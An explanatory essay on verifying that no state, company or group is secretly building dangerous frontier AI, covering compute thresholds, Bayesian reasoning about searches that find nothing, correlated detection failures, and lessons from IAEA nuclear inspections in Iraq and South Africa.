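# Confirming that no one is secretly developing dangerous AI

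## What would have to be shown, and about whom

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to a rule. Much of that work concerns things that exist, as when a state declares its missiles or its stocks of nerve agent and inspectors count them. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) depend on governments, or an international body acting for them, to do the harder job of establishing that no state, company or smaller group anywhere is secretly building AI able to cause a global catastrophe.

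The concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that lead the field are well known, but if they all announced a halt, that would not show whether anyone else was developing such systems.

### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could soon build AI able to cause a global catastrophe, and nothing reliably prevents it. An early use of the phrase comes from a fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a research nonprofit. MIRI argued that humanity needs a stable period to work out what a good long-run future looks like, because nobody can yet say with confidence. It reasoned that the acute risk period has to end before the stable period can begin, because people who expect an existential catastrophe within a few decades will make irreversible decisions in a hurry,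 and probably make them badly.

MIRI expected a technology to end it, most likely one that a careful project would develop with the help of an early, deliberately limited AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level ability or more). A follow-up note, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that this was the scenario MIRI would find least surprising if things went well, not MIRI's own plan, as some readers had thought.

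A newer group within the institute, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, has instead proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until someone can build it safely. The two routes have little in common politically, but both need the same evidence. The careful project of 2017 needed a lead long enough to spend time on safety, and it could not measure that lead without knowing about all its rivals. Members of the agreement would need to believe that the others had stopped.

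Even if every known developer has stopped, the remaining danger depends on the most advanced project anywhere, so one large enough hidden project would prolong the dangerous period just as a public one would. A government that believes its rival is cheating also has a reason to restart its own work, even if the belief is wrong. Under the Team's draft agreement, members could respond to a violation with anything from sanctions to the destruction of AI infrastructure. The Team's post on cheating calls this "verification at gunpoint". Under such rules, a false alarm could lead to war, and a missed project could lead to the catastrophe that the agreement was meant to prevent.

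In a covert project, the owner tries to develop prohibited or dangerous frontier AI and hides the effort from those checking for it. Much legitimate work is also secret. The careful project MIRI described in 2017, for example, would have had strong operational security and kept its research unpublished. A military laboratory is not covert if inspectors can examine its work, no matter how little the public knows about it. But a famous company that hides a forbidden training run on its own servers is running a covert project, and it may be hiding that run from its own government as well as from foreign ones.

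### What goes into frontier AI

A search has to look for something physical, usually compute, which means the computing capacity, or the total number of calculations, used to develop or run AI. Engineers count the calculations in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Most attention goes to training, the process of fitting a model to data. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may have passed it, because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

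Those calculations run on specialized chips, which few firms can make. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to fabricate them. The bottleneck is not complete, because China has its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

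Chips differ greatly in power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit of AI computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. The stock had tripled during 2025, so the figure for December is probably much higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the chip counts are based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and news stories. These sources can be used to estimate how many chips vendors have sold, but not to determine where each chip is now.

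Most of the chips that matter are in data centers, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. Epoch AI's count stood at 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and that hardware needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

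Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let the same compute produce a more capable AI, needs much less of all this. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites early research which found that, for about two-thirds of the recent innovations sampled, researchers had used less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Sixteen chips fit in a closet, so a search for large buildings will miss people who are working on ways to develop AI without them.

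### Actor, activity, size and date

The claim that no one is secretly developing dangerous AI can be checked only if it specifies the actors it covers, the activity it rules out, the size above which it applies and the date on which it was true.

Treaties are usually written with states in mind. A state can protect a site on its own territory, pay for it from a secret budget and punish anyone who reveals it. States' resources vary widely. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

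Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but these companies rent much of their capacity to others. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world total at that date, and the top laboratories together probably used less than half. Inspectors who checked every top laboratory would therefore probably still miss more than half of the world's AI compute.

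Small groups are the hardest to assess. MIRI wrote in 2017 that AGI might come from anything between a small startup and a large multinational collaboration, depending in part on how much capital the early systems needed. At the current cost of frontier training, a small group seems unlikely to be a threat, but cheaper methods would change that. One reader of the Technical Governance Team's post raised the case of Latin American drug cartels, which have money, an interest in unusual weapons and, once everyone else has stopped, a strong incentive to continue. The Team granted that the problem was "non-trivial", but replied that monitored chips would keep their legal uses, leaving few for criminals to buy, and that states would suppress smuggling and recruitment as they do for other weapons of mass destruction. This answer is reasonable for a project that needs tens of thousands of chips, but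 much weaker for one that needs a few hundred.

The prohibited activity also has to be specified. A large training run is the most obvious activity to prohibit and the easiest to describe. Research on better methods can continue with little hardware, as the figure of 16 H100s suggests, and it makes every later training run more dangerous for its size. Proposals to restrict such research are less developed than those on chips. A covert project could also use AI systems as researchers, running thousands of copies of an existing model to write code and test ideas, without any large training run at the start. The Team's draft would allow people to keep running today's models, so the forbidden use could look much like the permitted one from the outside. The Team's post assumed that AI was not yet driving AI research and predicted that verification would become harder once it did. That assumption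 is now dated, because AI systems do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories.

Monitoring needs some lower size limit, because nobody can inspect every gaming computer. The Team would have developers report any training above 10²² FLOP, 1/50,000 of what Grok 4 took. Sixteen H100s could reach that in under three weeks. The number of chips that would escape monitoring altogether is much less certain. According to the post, it is at a guess between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and could probably be low enough not to be a major concern.

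A rough calculation shows how much it matters where in that range the true figure lies. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. If a project gets 40 percent of that in practice, 10,000 of the chips would need about four years to match Grok 4's training compute, and 500,000 would need about a month. Those 500,000 chips would be only 2.5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed in May 2026. Inspectors could locate more than 97 percent of the world's AI compute and still miss enough for a frontier training run, so the author's optimism is justified at the low end of the guess but hardly at the high end.

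Any finding describes the world on the day of the last good evidence, and it becomes outdated. Chip production adds to the stock, and algorithmic progress makes each hidden chip more useful, so a limit that was safe in one year may be too generous two years later. The Team points out that chips also burn out with use, which should shrink a hidden stock that its owner cannot replenish, but it knows of no good estimate of how long this takes. Since the acute risk period is about what someone could *soon* build, showing that nobody is building a dangerous system today is not enough. Those checking must also be able to repeat the search in less time than a new project would need to build one from nothing.

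### Why "dangerous" needs a number

A ban on "dangerous AI" cannot be verified unless the term is defined more precisely. Two honest inspectors could look at the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous, and a government accused of cheating could always find an expert to say that it was not. Testing what a model can do would be the most direct remedy, but it requires access to the model, which the owner of a covert project will not give. The remaining option is to define the ban by quantities that leave traces outside the project: chips, electricity, calculations, money and people.

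A checkable claim might be that on December 1, 2026, no actor controlled more than 10,000 H100-equivalents outside declared sites (those the owner has reported to the verifying body), and no one had trained a model above 10²² FLOP without reporting it. Inspectors could gather evidence for or against each part. But these numbers are only proxies for danger. Some training runs above the limit will be harmless, and a clever enough method, or a large enough number of AI researchers, could produce something dangerous below it. Claims about research are harder to check because there is no agreed quantity to measure. The Technical Governance Team says it does not yet have a good, specific definition of the research it wants to restrict.

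### Two ways to hide

Someone who wants to break such a rule can use an undeclared site, one that the verifying body does not know about. The owner might fill it with chips set aside before the agreement began, smuggled chips, or modified gaming hardware, though the Team considers the gaming hardware very vulnerable to detection. The declaration would then be incomplete because it omits the site, even if everything it lists is correct.

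An offender can also use a declared site for an undeclared purpose. Inspectors know the building and have counted the chips, but a forbidden training job is running there among thousands of ordinary ones. The offender may not own the building or even be in the same country, because computing capacity can be rented. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

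Evidence that no secret site exists is almost useless for showing that no forbidden training is happening at a declared site, and the reverse is also true. Satellite pictures may reveal an unknown building, but they cannot distinguish a forbidden training job from a permitted one at a known site. A perfect record of every calculation at declared sites would not reveal an undeclared one. This is one reason designs for AI verification tend to combine several independent layers of checks.

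### Where things stand in December 2026

No agreement in force requires any state to prove that it has no covert AI project. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the channel as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A government chooses what to report through an incident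 channel, and one with a covert project would have every reason not to disclose it.

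## What a search that finds nothing can prove

Unlike an incident channel, a search does not depend on governments' candor, but a search that finds nothing is ambiguous. If an international inspectorate spends a year using satellites, chip records and informants to look for a covert project and finds none, either there is no project or the inspectors missed it. They cannot tell directly which is true, but they can use probability theory to calculate how likely each is, given some assumptions.

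### Can anyone prove a negative?

Failing to find a trace counts against a hypothesis if someone has looked for the trace and it is more likely to exist if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is some evidence that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left tracks. But a person who never leaves the cabin will see no tracks whether a bear came or not. In June 2002 the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said of the search for banned weapons in Iraq that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". The philosopher Christopher Stephens argued in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011) that this common saying is usually false.

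Stephens then adds a friend who is staying in the cabin and likes to cover up bear tracks. Clean snow is now just as likely with a bear as without one, so it is no longer evidence either way. The owner of a covert project, like this friend, tries to hide the traces. Few owners will hide every trace, however, and as long as they leave some, finding none is still some evidence that there is no project.

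Elliott Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) works through similar questions about fossils and fishing. In the fishing example, which comes from the physicist Arthur Eddington, a net with a wide mesh catches only large fish, so the catch can't show whether the lake also has small ones. Likewise, a search for large data centers that finds nothing is evidence only about projects big enough for the search to detect.

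Rumsfeld could reply that no number of failed searches *entails* that the weapons do not exist, and Stephens grants this. But the same is true of almost any conclusion from evidence, and governments act on such conclusions all the time. It is more useful to narrow the claim until a search can cover it. In an example from *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019), someone who looks along a bookshelf and sees only books concludes that the keys are not there. That is reasonable, but the keys could still be elsewhere in the house. Stephens suggests that a report of absent evidence should carry a date, for example that there were no suspicious buildings large enough for banned weapons in the last year.

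Inspectors could support a claim about AI to a stated level of confidence in the same way, if the claim is limited in size, place and time, like the earlier example of 10,000 H100-equivalents outside declared sites. But the reply to Rumsfeld works only if those limits cover everything dangerous.

### The arithmetic of an empty search

Let *p* be the chance, judged before the search, that a covert project exists. Let *d* be the detection probability, meaning the chance that monitoring would have found a project of a given size by a given time, if one existed. A search can come up empty because a project exists and the monitors miss it, which has probability p(1 − d), or because there is no project, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that a project exists after an empty search is the share of missed projects in that total:

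p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If *p* is 20 percent, there is a project in 200 out of 1,000 cases. If *d* is 50 percent, the monitors find 100 of these projects and miss the other 100. They also find nothing in the 800 cases without a project, so there is a hidden project in 100 of the 900 cases where the search finds nothing, or 11 percent. If *d* is 90 percent, the monitors miss only 20 projects, and the chance falls to 20 in 820, or 2.4 percent.

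The table gives the chance that remains for other values. All of these inputs are illustrations, since nobody has measured either quantity.

| Chance before the search (*p*) | *d* = 50% | *d* = 90% | *d* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

An official who trusts a rival government might put the chance that it has a secret project at 5 percent, while a more skeptical colleague might put it at 50. If a search that would catch 90 percent of such projects (*d* = 90 percent) finds nothing, their estimates fall to 0.5 and 9.1 percent. That may be enough for the first official to sign an agreement, but not for the skeptic. To bring the skeptic down to 1 percent, the monitors would need to catch 99 projects in 100.

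### Where the two numbers could come from

The prior has to come from judgment about motives, resources and past conduct. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes a case in which analysts had to set a prior by judgment and later learned how accurate it was. The airliner crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and after two years of failed searches the French investigators asked the analysts for a map of where the wreck might be. No one could rerun the crash to measure how often the plane would come down in each place, so the analysts combined three scenarios and chose the weights (35, 35 and 30 percent) after talking to the investigators.

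They did have data from nine earlier accidents in which crews had lost control at cruising altitude. There is no comparable record for covert AI projects, because no agreement of this kind has been in force. An analyst can use the history of nuclear or biological weapons instead, but has to decide which is the right comparison, and the answer depends largely on that choice.

The prior also depends on the detection probability, because an owner who expects to be caught may not start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this argument in its scenario *Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader objected that China could gain from cheating even if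 the hidden project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States in the meantime. If the reader is right, good monitoring deters cheating less than the group supposes.

Deterrence also tends to lower *d*, because owners who think they would be caught mostly stay out, and the projects that do exist will tend to be the ones with good hiding places. Monitors might estimate *d* by hiding mock sites and counting how many their colleagues find, but this will overstate *d* if the mock sites are easier to find than the real ones. Past successes are not much of a guide either, because monitors can't count the projects they missed.

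Published estimates of *d* for AI are rough. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that monitors could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They cannot rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project writes that many on its team had different intuitions about covert projects, and that it remains substantially uncertain.

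The Air France team knew from earlier searches that detection estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' opinions tend to be optimistic, so it capped every sensor's detection probability at 90 percent. The search from the air and from ships had found no debris for almost six days, which seemed so unlikely for a working search that the team assumed a 70 percent chance that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason. The same discount would reduce a nominal *d* of 90 percent to 27 percent, and an empty search would then lower a prior of 20 percent only to about 15 percent.

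### Checks that fail together

Monitors can combine weak methods into a strong search. Suppose that satellites, chip records and informants would each detect a secret project 60 percent of the time, and that their failures are independent. All three would miss it 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If monitors initially put the chance that a project exists at 20 percent, finding nothing would lower it to about 1.6 percent.

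Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a single failure defeats all three methods. The owner may have a source inside the inspectorate, or all three teams may be using the same list of suspect sites, which leaves out the right one. In the other 70 percent of cases, the methods work as before. The chance of a miss rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.064, or about 34 percent, and after a search that finds nothing, there is still about an 8 percent chance that a secret project exists.

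More methods of the same kind would barely help. With six methods instead of three, the remaining probability is still 7 percent, and adding more cannot lower it, because the shared failure would defeat them too. If the inspectorate instead reduced the chance of that failure from 30 percent to 10 percent, three methods would leave less than 4 percent. A government that wants more confidence should therefore spend money on finding out what could blind all its methods at once before it pays for another method.

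Some shared weaknesses are physical. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining independent methods, but their own analysis shows that satellite surveillance and electricity monitoring become less effective in the same way as a facility gets smaller. A small site is hard to spot from above and in power records for much the same reason, so using both methods is worth less than twice as much as using one.

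The search for the Air France wreck failed in this way. The plane carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon that should have sent out sound pulses under water. Two ships spent 31 days listening for them. The team later put the chance that a single beacon had survived the crash at 80 percent. If one beacon's survival didn't depend on the other's, the ships had a 92 percent chance of detecting at least one within range. If the beacons always survived or failed together, the chance was 72 percent. The team settled on 77 percent, mostly because it thought the crash would have affected both beacons in similar ways.

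The wreck was in an area that the ships had already covered thoroughly. Investigators recovered one of the plane's two beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, but it produced no signal. Both beacons had probably failed. The team had doubted them enough to draw a second map that assumed they had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of it. In 2011 a new search found the wreck within a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (Welsh, 2014) pointed out that searchers would never have found the plane if they had treated the area as already cleared.

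A hidden shared failure also limits how much agreement can prove. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which every witness picks the same suspect. The model starts with even odds of guilt and uses witness error rates from experiments. It also assumes that 1 percent of line-ups have a flaw, such as a suspect who stands out from the others, that leads 90 percent of witnesses to choose the suspect whether guilty or not. Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95 percent. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees makes guilt *less* likely, because it becomes more likely that a flawed line-up produced the agreement.

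### Many possible owners

The calculations so far consider a single actor, but an agreement has to cover every actor able to run a covert project. Suppose there are ten, and excellent monitoring has reduced the probability that each is running one to 1 percent. If they act independently, the chance that at least one is running a covert project is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10 percent. To reduce that to 1 percent, the monitors would have to bring the probability for each actor down to about 0.1 percent. From a prior of 20 percent, this requires a detection probability of 99.6 percent for each actor.

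The actors may not be independent. If all ten would cheat in the same circumstances, such as after a rumor that the agreement was about to collapse, the chance that at least one is active could be as low as 1 percent, and it cannot be higher than 10 percent. Assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case here, although it was the optimistic assumption for detection methods.

Small groups make the total chance harder to estimate. A hundred of them with a 0.1 percent chance each give the same total of almost 10 percent, and inspectors are unlikely to have good enough evidence to tell 0.1 percent from 1 percent for a group they have barely heard of.

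### What to do with the alarms

The formula assumes that a search finds nothing when there is no project, but in practice the search will find many things that look suspicious. A method that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites will produce about ten false alarms for every 1,000 sites it screens.

The real number of sites depends on how large a data center must be to worry the monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for those that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents. An error rate of 1 percent would produce about 3 to 13 false alarms at the 10-megawatt threshold and 100 to 300 at the 0.1-megawatt threshold. These figures leave out other buildings with a heavy, steady demand for power,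 such as the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified in the United States.

The value of a search depends on how inspectors follow up its alarms. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that one of 1,000 sites hides a project, and that screening flags a site with a project 90 percent of the time and a site without one 1 percent of the time. Suppose also that the screening produces ten alarms. If inspectors visit all ten sites and correctly clear them, the chance of a hidden project falls to 2.4 percent, as before. If one owner refuses entry and inspectors clear the other nine sites, the chance falls to 4.5 percent, even without counting the refusal as suspicious. If they follow up none of the alarms, it stays at 20 percent, because they would expect about ten alarms whether or not a project existed.

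Inspectors could set the method to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more real projects. They should worry most if the system raises no alarms at all. If a working system wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites, it would check 1,000 of them without raising an alarm only about once in 23,000 tries, so a broken sensor or a corrupted data feed is a much more likely explanation.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) begins with an earlier diplomatic dispute over this problem. In early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed mainly over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Seismometers register earthquakes as well as explosions, and the inspections were meant to settle the doubtful cases.

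### Why a clean result expires

Suppose monitors can rule out any hidden project with more than a tenth of the compute a dangerous system needs. This gives them a tenfold safety margin. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every year, the margin is gone in 3.3 years, and a project small enough to escape the monitors could then be dangerous.

Halving every year is at the slow end of current estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which efficiency improved by a factor of two to six a year. At a factor of six, the tenfold margin lasts about 15 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, which would use up the margin in 20 to 27 months. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a much wider range, from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times a year, the margin lasts less than seven months.

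That top figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute that any model has so far needed to reach a given level of ability. This is close to the relevant measure for a covert project, whose owner may be content to copy what others have done. But the result depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and all such estimates are fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

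A small project might also not benefit at the full rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence, partly extrapolated, that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as compute grows. If that pattern holds, someone with 1,000 hidden chips would gain less from each year of progress than the headline rates suggest, and the margin would last longer. Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress comes from better data instead, which a small project could also use if it could get it.

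The margin also shrinks when the hidden stock of chips grows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If smugglers kept diverting the same small share of sales, the computing power they diverted each quarter would grow just as fast. If a hidden stock doubled every year while the compute needed halved, a tenfold margin would last 20 months, rather than the 40 it would last with a constant stock.

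Someone may also start a new project the day after the search ends. If the chance of that is 5 percent a year, a remaining 2.4 percent chance of a secret project grows to about 7 percent after a year without further checks. Inspectors can keep the chance low by searching again, but as the size of site needed to develop dangerous AI falls, each search has to find smaller sites among more innocent ones. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governance based on compute would then probably be infeasible, however often inspectors searched.

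## What nuclear inspections found and missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has been checking for secret weapons work for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, almost every state without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and to let the agency verify this. The agency's inspectors failed to notice one weapons program for about ten years, and in another case they reached a correct finding that the United States and Britain refused to accept.

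### How inspectors check a declaration

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which contains far more of the isotope U-235 than natural uranium. Producing this material is the hardest part of making a weapon (Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023), so the IAEA concentrates on tracking it. Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then weigh containers, take samples, attach seals that reveal tampering and leave cameras running between visits. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026).

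The agency's inspectors try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly what a state would need for one weapon: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. They aim to do so within one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly the state could turn the material into a bomb. For the most sensitive material, their goal is a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent. Baker notes that critics find these goals too lax, arguing that a weapon could take as little as an eighth of the official quantity and that modern enrichment is too fast for the timetable.

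Random sampling makes such goals practical. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers, and the owner has skimmed a little uranium from 50 of them. If inspectors carefully measure 45 containers chosen at random, there is about a 10 percent chance (0.95^45) that they miss every one of the 50. Measuring 90 containers reduces this to 1 percent. If the owner has instead emptied one or two containers, a small sample would probably miss them, so inspectors also make quick, rough checks of many more.

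Baker found no case of a state trying to take a significant quantity from a facility under these checks. But inspectors can only sample containers they know about, and the states that came closest to secretly building a bomb relied mostly on undeclared buildings.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the uranium it had declared at its research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. According to Baute's *Timeline Iraq* (2004), the checks had enough loopholes for Iraq to begin a secret weapons program and keep it hidden for a decade. Iraq did some of the work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

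The inspectors were doing the job that governments had given them, since negotiators had not designed the standard agreement between the IAEA and a state, known as a comprehensive safeguards agreement, to find secret plants. According to Baker, experts offer several explanations: the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to spot and report any secret plant, they thought most states lacked the skill to build one, and they did not believe that governments would let inspectors go wherever they liked. Iraq showed that they had relied too much on the intelligence agencies. Because the inspections had almost no chance of detecting an undeclared plant, years of clean results were almost no evidence that none existed.

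Iraq's nuclear weapons program was large. A map in Physics Today (1992) shows experimental work at Tuwaitha, industrial sites at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat for separating U-235 with giant magnets, and a center for bomb design at Al Atheer. Iraq could have had large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, a study by the Institute for Science and International Security. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to make a bomb quickly from uranium the IAEA was already inspecting, but wartime bombing destroyed equipment it needed.

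All this came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council required it to declare its nuclear program and gave inspectors far greater powers. Iraq at first claimed that it had nothing relevant. At the IAEA's insistence, it sent a new declaration on April 27, 1991, which listed its known holdings fairly accurately but left out every site built specifically for the weapons program. According to an IAEA report in the United Nations archive, the first inspections aimed to test both the accuracy and the completeness of Iraq's declarations.

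In June the Iraqi military refused to let a team enter sites, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Iraq had stripped the magnet equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya and was hiding it elsewhere, according to an IAEA account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). After a confrontation at Falluja, Iraq issued a revised declaration but still denied the purpose of Al Atheer. In late September inspectors searched buildings that held documents on weapons development, and by the end of the October inspection Iraqi officials had acknowledged the weapons program, according to the IAEA's *Rapport sur la septième inspection effectuée en Iraq* (1991). Even with extraordinary powers over a defeated country, inspectors needed about six months to get that admission.

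### South Africa's dismantled bombs

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before joining the NPT in 1991. Foreign governments had suspected a program since satellites spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977, but the full account came from South Africa. Inspectors had to establish whether it had given up everything.

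They did this with a material balance, an account that compares what a state produced with what inspectors can locate, so that any gap shows what may be hidden. An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys U-235. Whatever enters in the natural uranium must leave in either the enriched product or the waste. If the plant takes in an amount *F* of uranium, the amount of product *P* is

P = F × (f − w) / (e − w)

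where *f*, *e* and *w* are the shares of U-235 in the natural uranium, the product and the waste.

A plant that enriches 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent U-235, to 90 percent U-235 makes about 458 kg of product if its waste contains 0.30 percent U-235. If the waste contains 0.33 percent, the plant makes only about 425 kg. An owner who reported 0.33 percent when the true figure was 0.30 percent could hide 33 kg of product, enough for a bomb by the IAEA's measure.

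These numbers are only an illustration, but the real inspectors faced the same difficulty with a South African plant that had run for years. They compared its daily operating records with the remaining material, and the IAEA concluded that South Africa's declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced. South Africa had let them see the records, visit the sites and question the people who had done the work. A government that is still hiding something has much more reason to withhold or falsify such evidence, though false accounts can also expose the deception. Around the same time, early inspections in North Korea showed that the state had processed more plutonium than it claimed.

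### The Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion

After Iraq, governments wanted the IAEA to look for undeclared sites as well. The agency found that its existing agreements allowed some methods it had not been using, including environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material. Enrichment scatters such particles, which are very hard to remove completely.

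Other powers required a new agreement with each state. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a template for these agreements, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most states now use for enrichment. A secret program would probably rely on some of these activities, so each additional report gives inspectors another chance to find a contradiction in the state's account. Inspectors can visit a reported location with 24 hours' notice, or an ordinary nuclear site with as little as two hours' notice.

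Inspectors can also ask to visit other places anywhere in the country. They start by taking environmental samples there and can use further methods only if the results are inconclusive. A government that says it cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way. Baker explains that states had worried about how intrusive the visits would be and whether their own constitutions would allow them.

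If the IAEA has finished evaluating a state with both agreements and found no sign of diverted material or undeclared activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. This is the closest thing in arms control to an official finding that a country has no secret program, but the agency does not draw it for most states. For 2025, it drew the conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The IAEA reported that the total was also 75 in 2024, when 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements.

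The conclusion is more informative because the agency is reluctant to draw it. The agency withheld the conclusion from Ukraine for 2025 because the war stopped inspectors from verifying some material, even though they had found nothing to suggest a weapons program.

The reliability of the 75 conclusions is harder to judge. Baker reports that no state under the Additional Protocol is known to have had a major secret success, but also that hardly any are known to have tried. The protocol may have deterred them, or they may never have wanted a bomb. Once the IAEA has drawn its conclusion about a state, it inspects the state's declared sites less often and analyzes fewer samples, on the grounds that stolen material is less dangerous where there is no secret plant to process it. If the conclusion is wrong, inspectors will have relaxed their checks in a state that does have such a plant.

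### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 1997 the IAEA reported that it had a coherent picture of Iraq's old program and no indication that Iraq had produced a weapon, as Dillon recalled in *L’AIEA en Iraq* (2002). According to a later IAEA report, inspectors had dismantled the program by the time they left in December 1998, ahead of American and British air strikes. For almost the next four years, no one was there to check whether Iraq had restarted it.

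British and American officials believed that Iraq had continued its weapons program after the inspectors left. Prime Minister Tony Blair said so in September 2002 in his introduction to the UK Government's *Iraq's Weapons Of Mass Destruction*. A CIA paper the next month, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, argued that Iraq had never explained major gaps in its declarations and had offered "no credible proof" that it had destroyed everything. The IAEA (2002) replied to the British document that only new inspections could lead to verifiable conclusions.

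Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and by late January had made 139 nuclear inspections at 106 locations, including sites named by other governments and buildings that satellite images showed were new or altered since 1998. They found no prohibited nuclear activity. In March, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council about their progress in determining whether Iraq had revived its nuclear program, which the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* calls the "central question". He said that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic, and that the evidence suggested some suspicious aluminum tubes were for rockets rather than centrifuges. He also said that industry had decayed at most Iraqi sites and that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived program.

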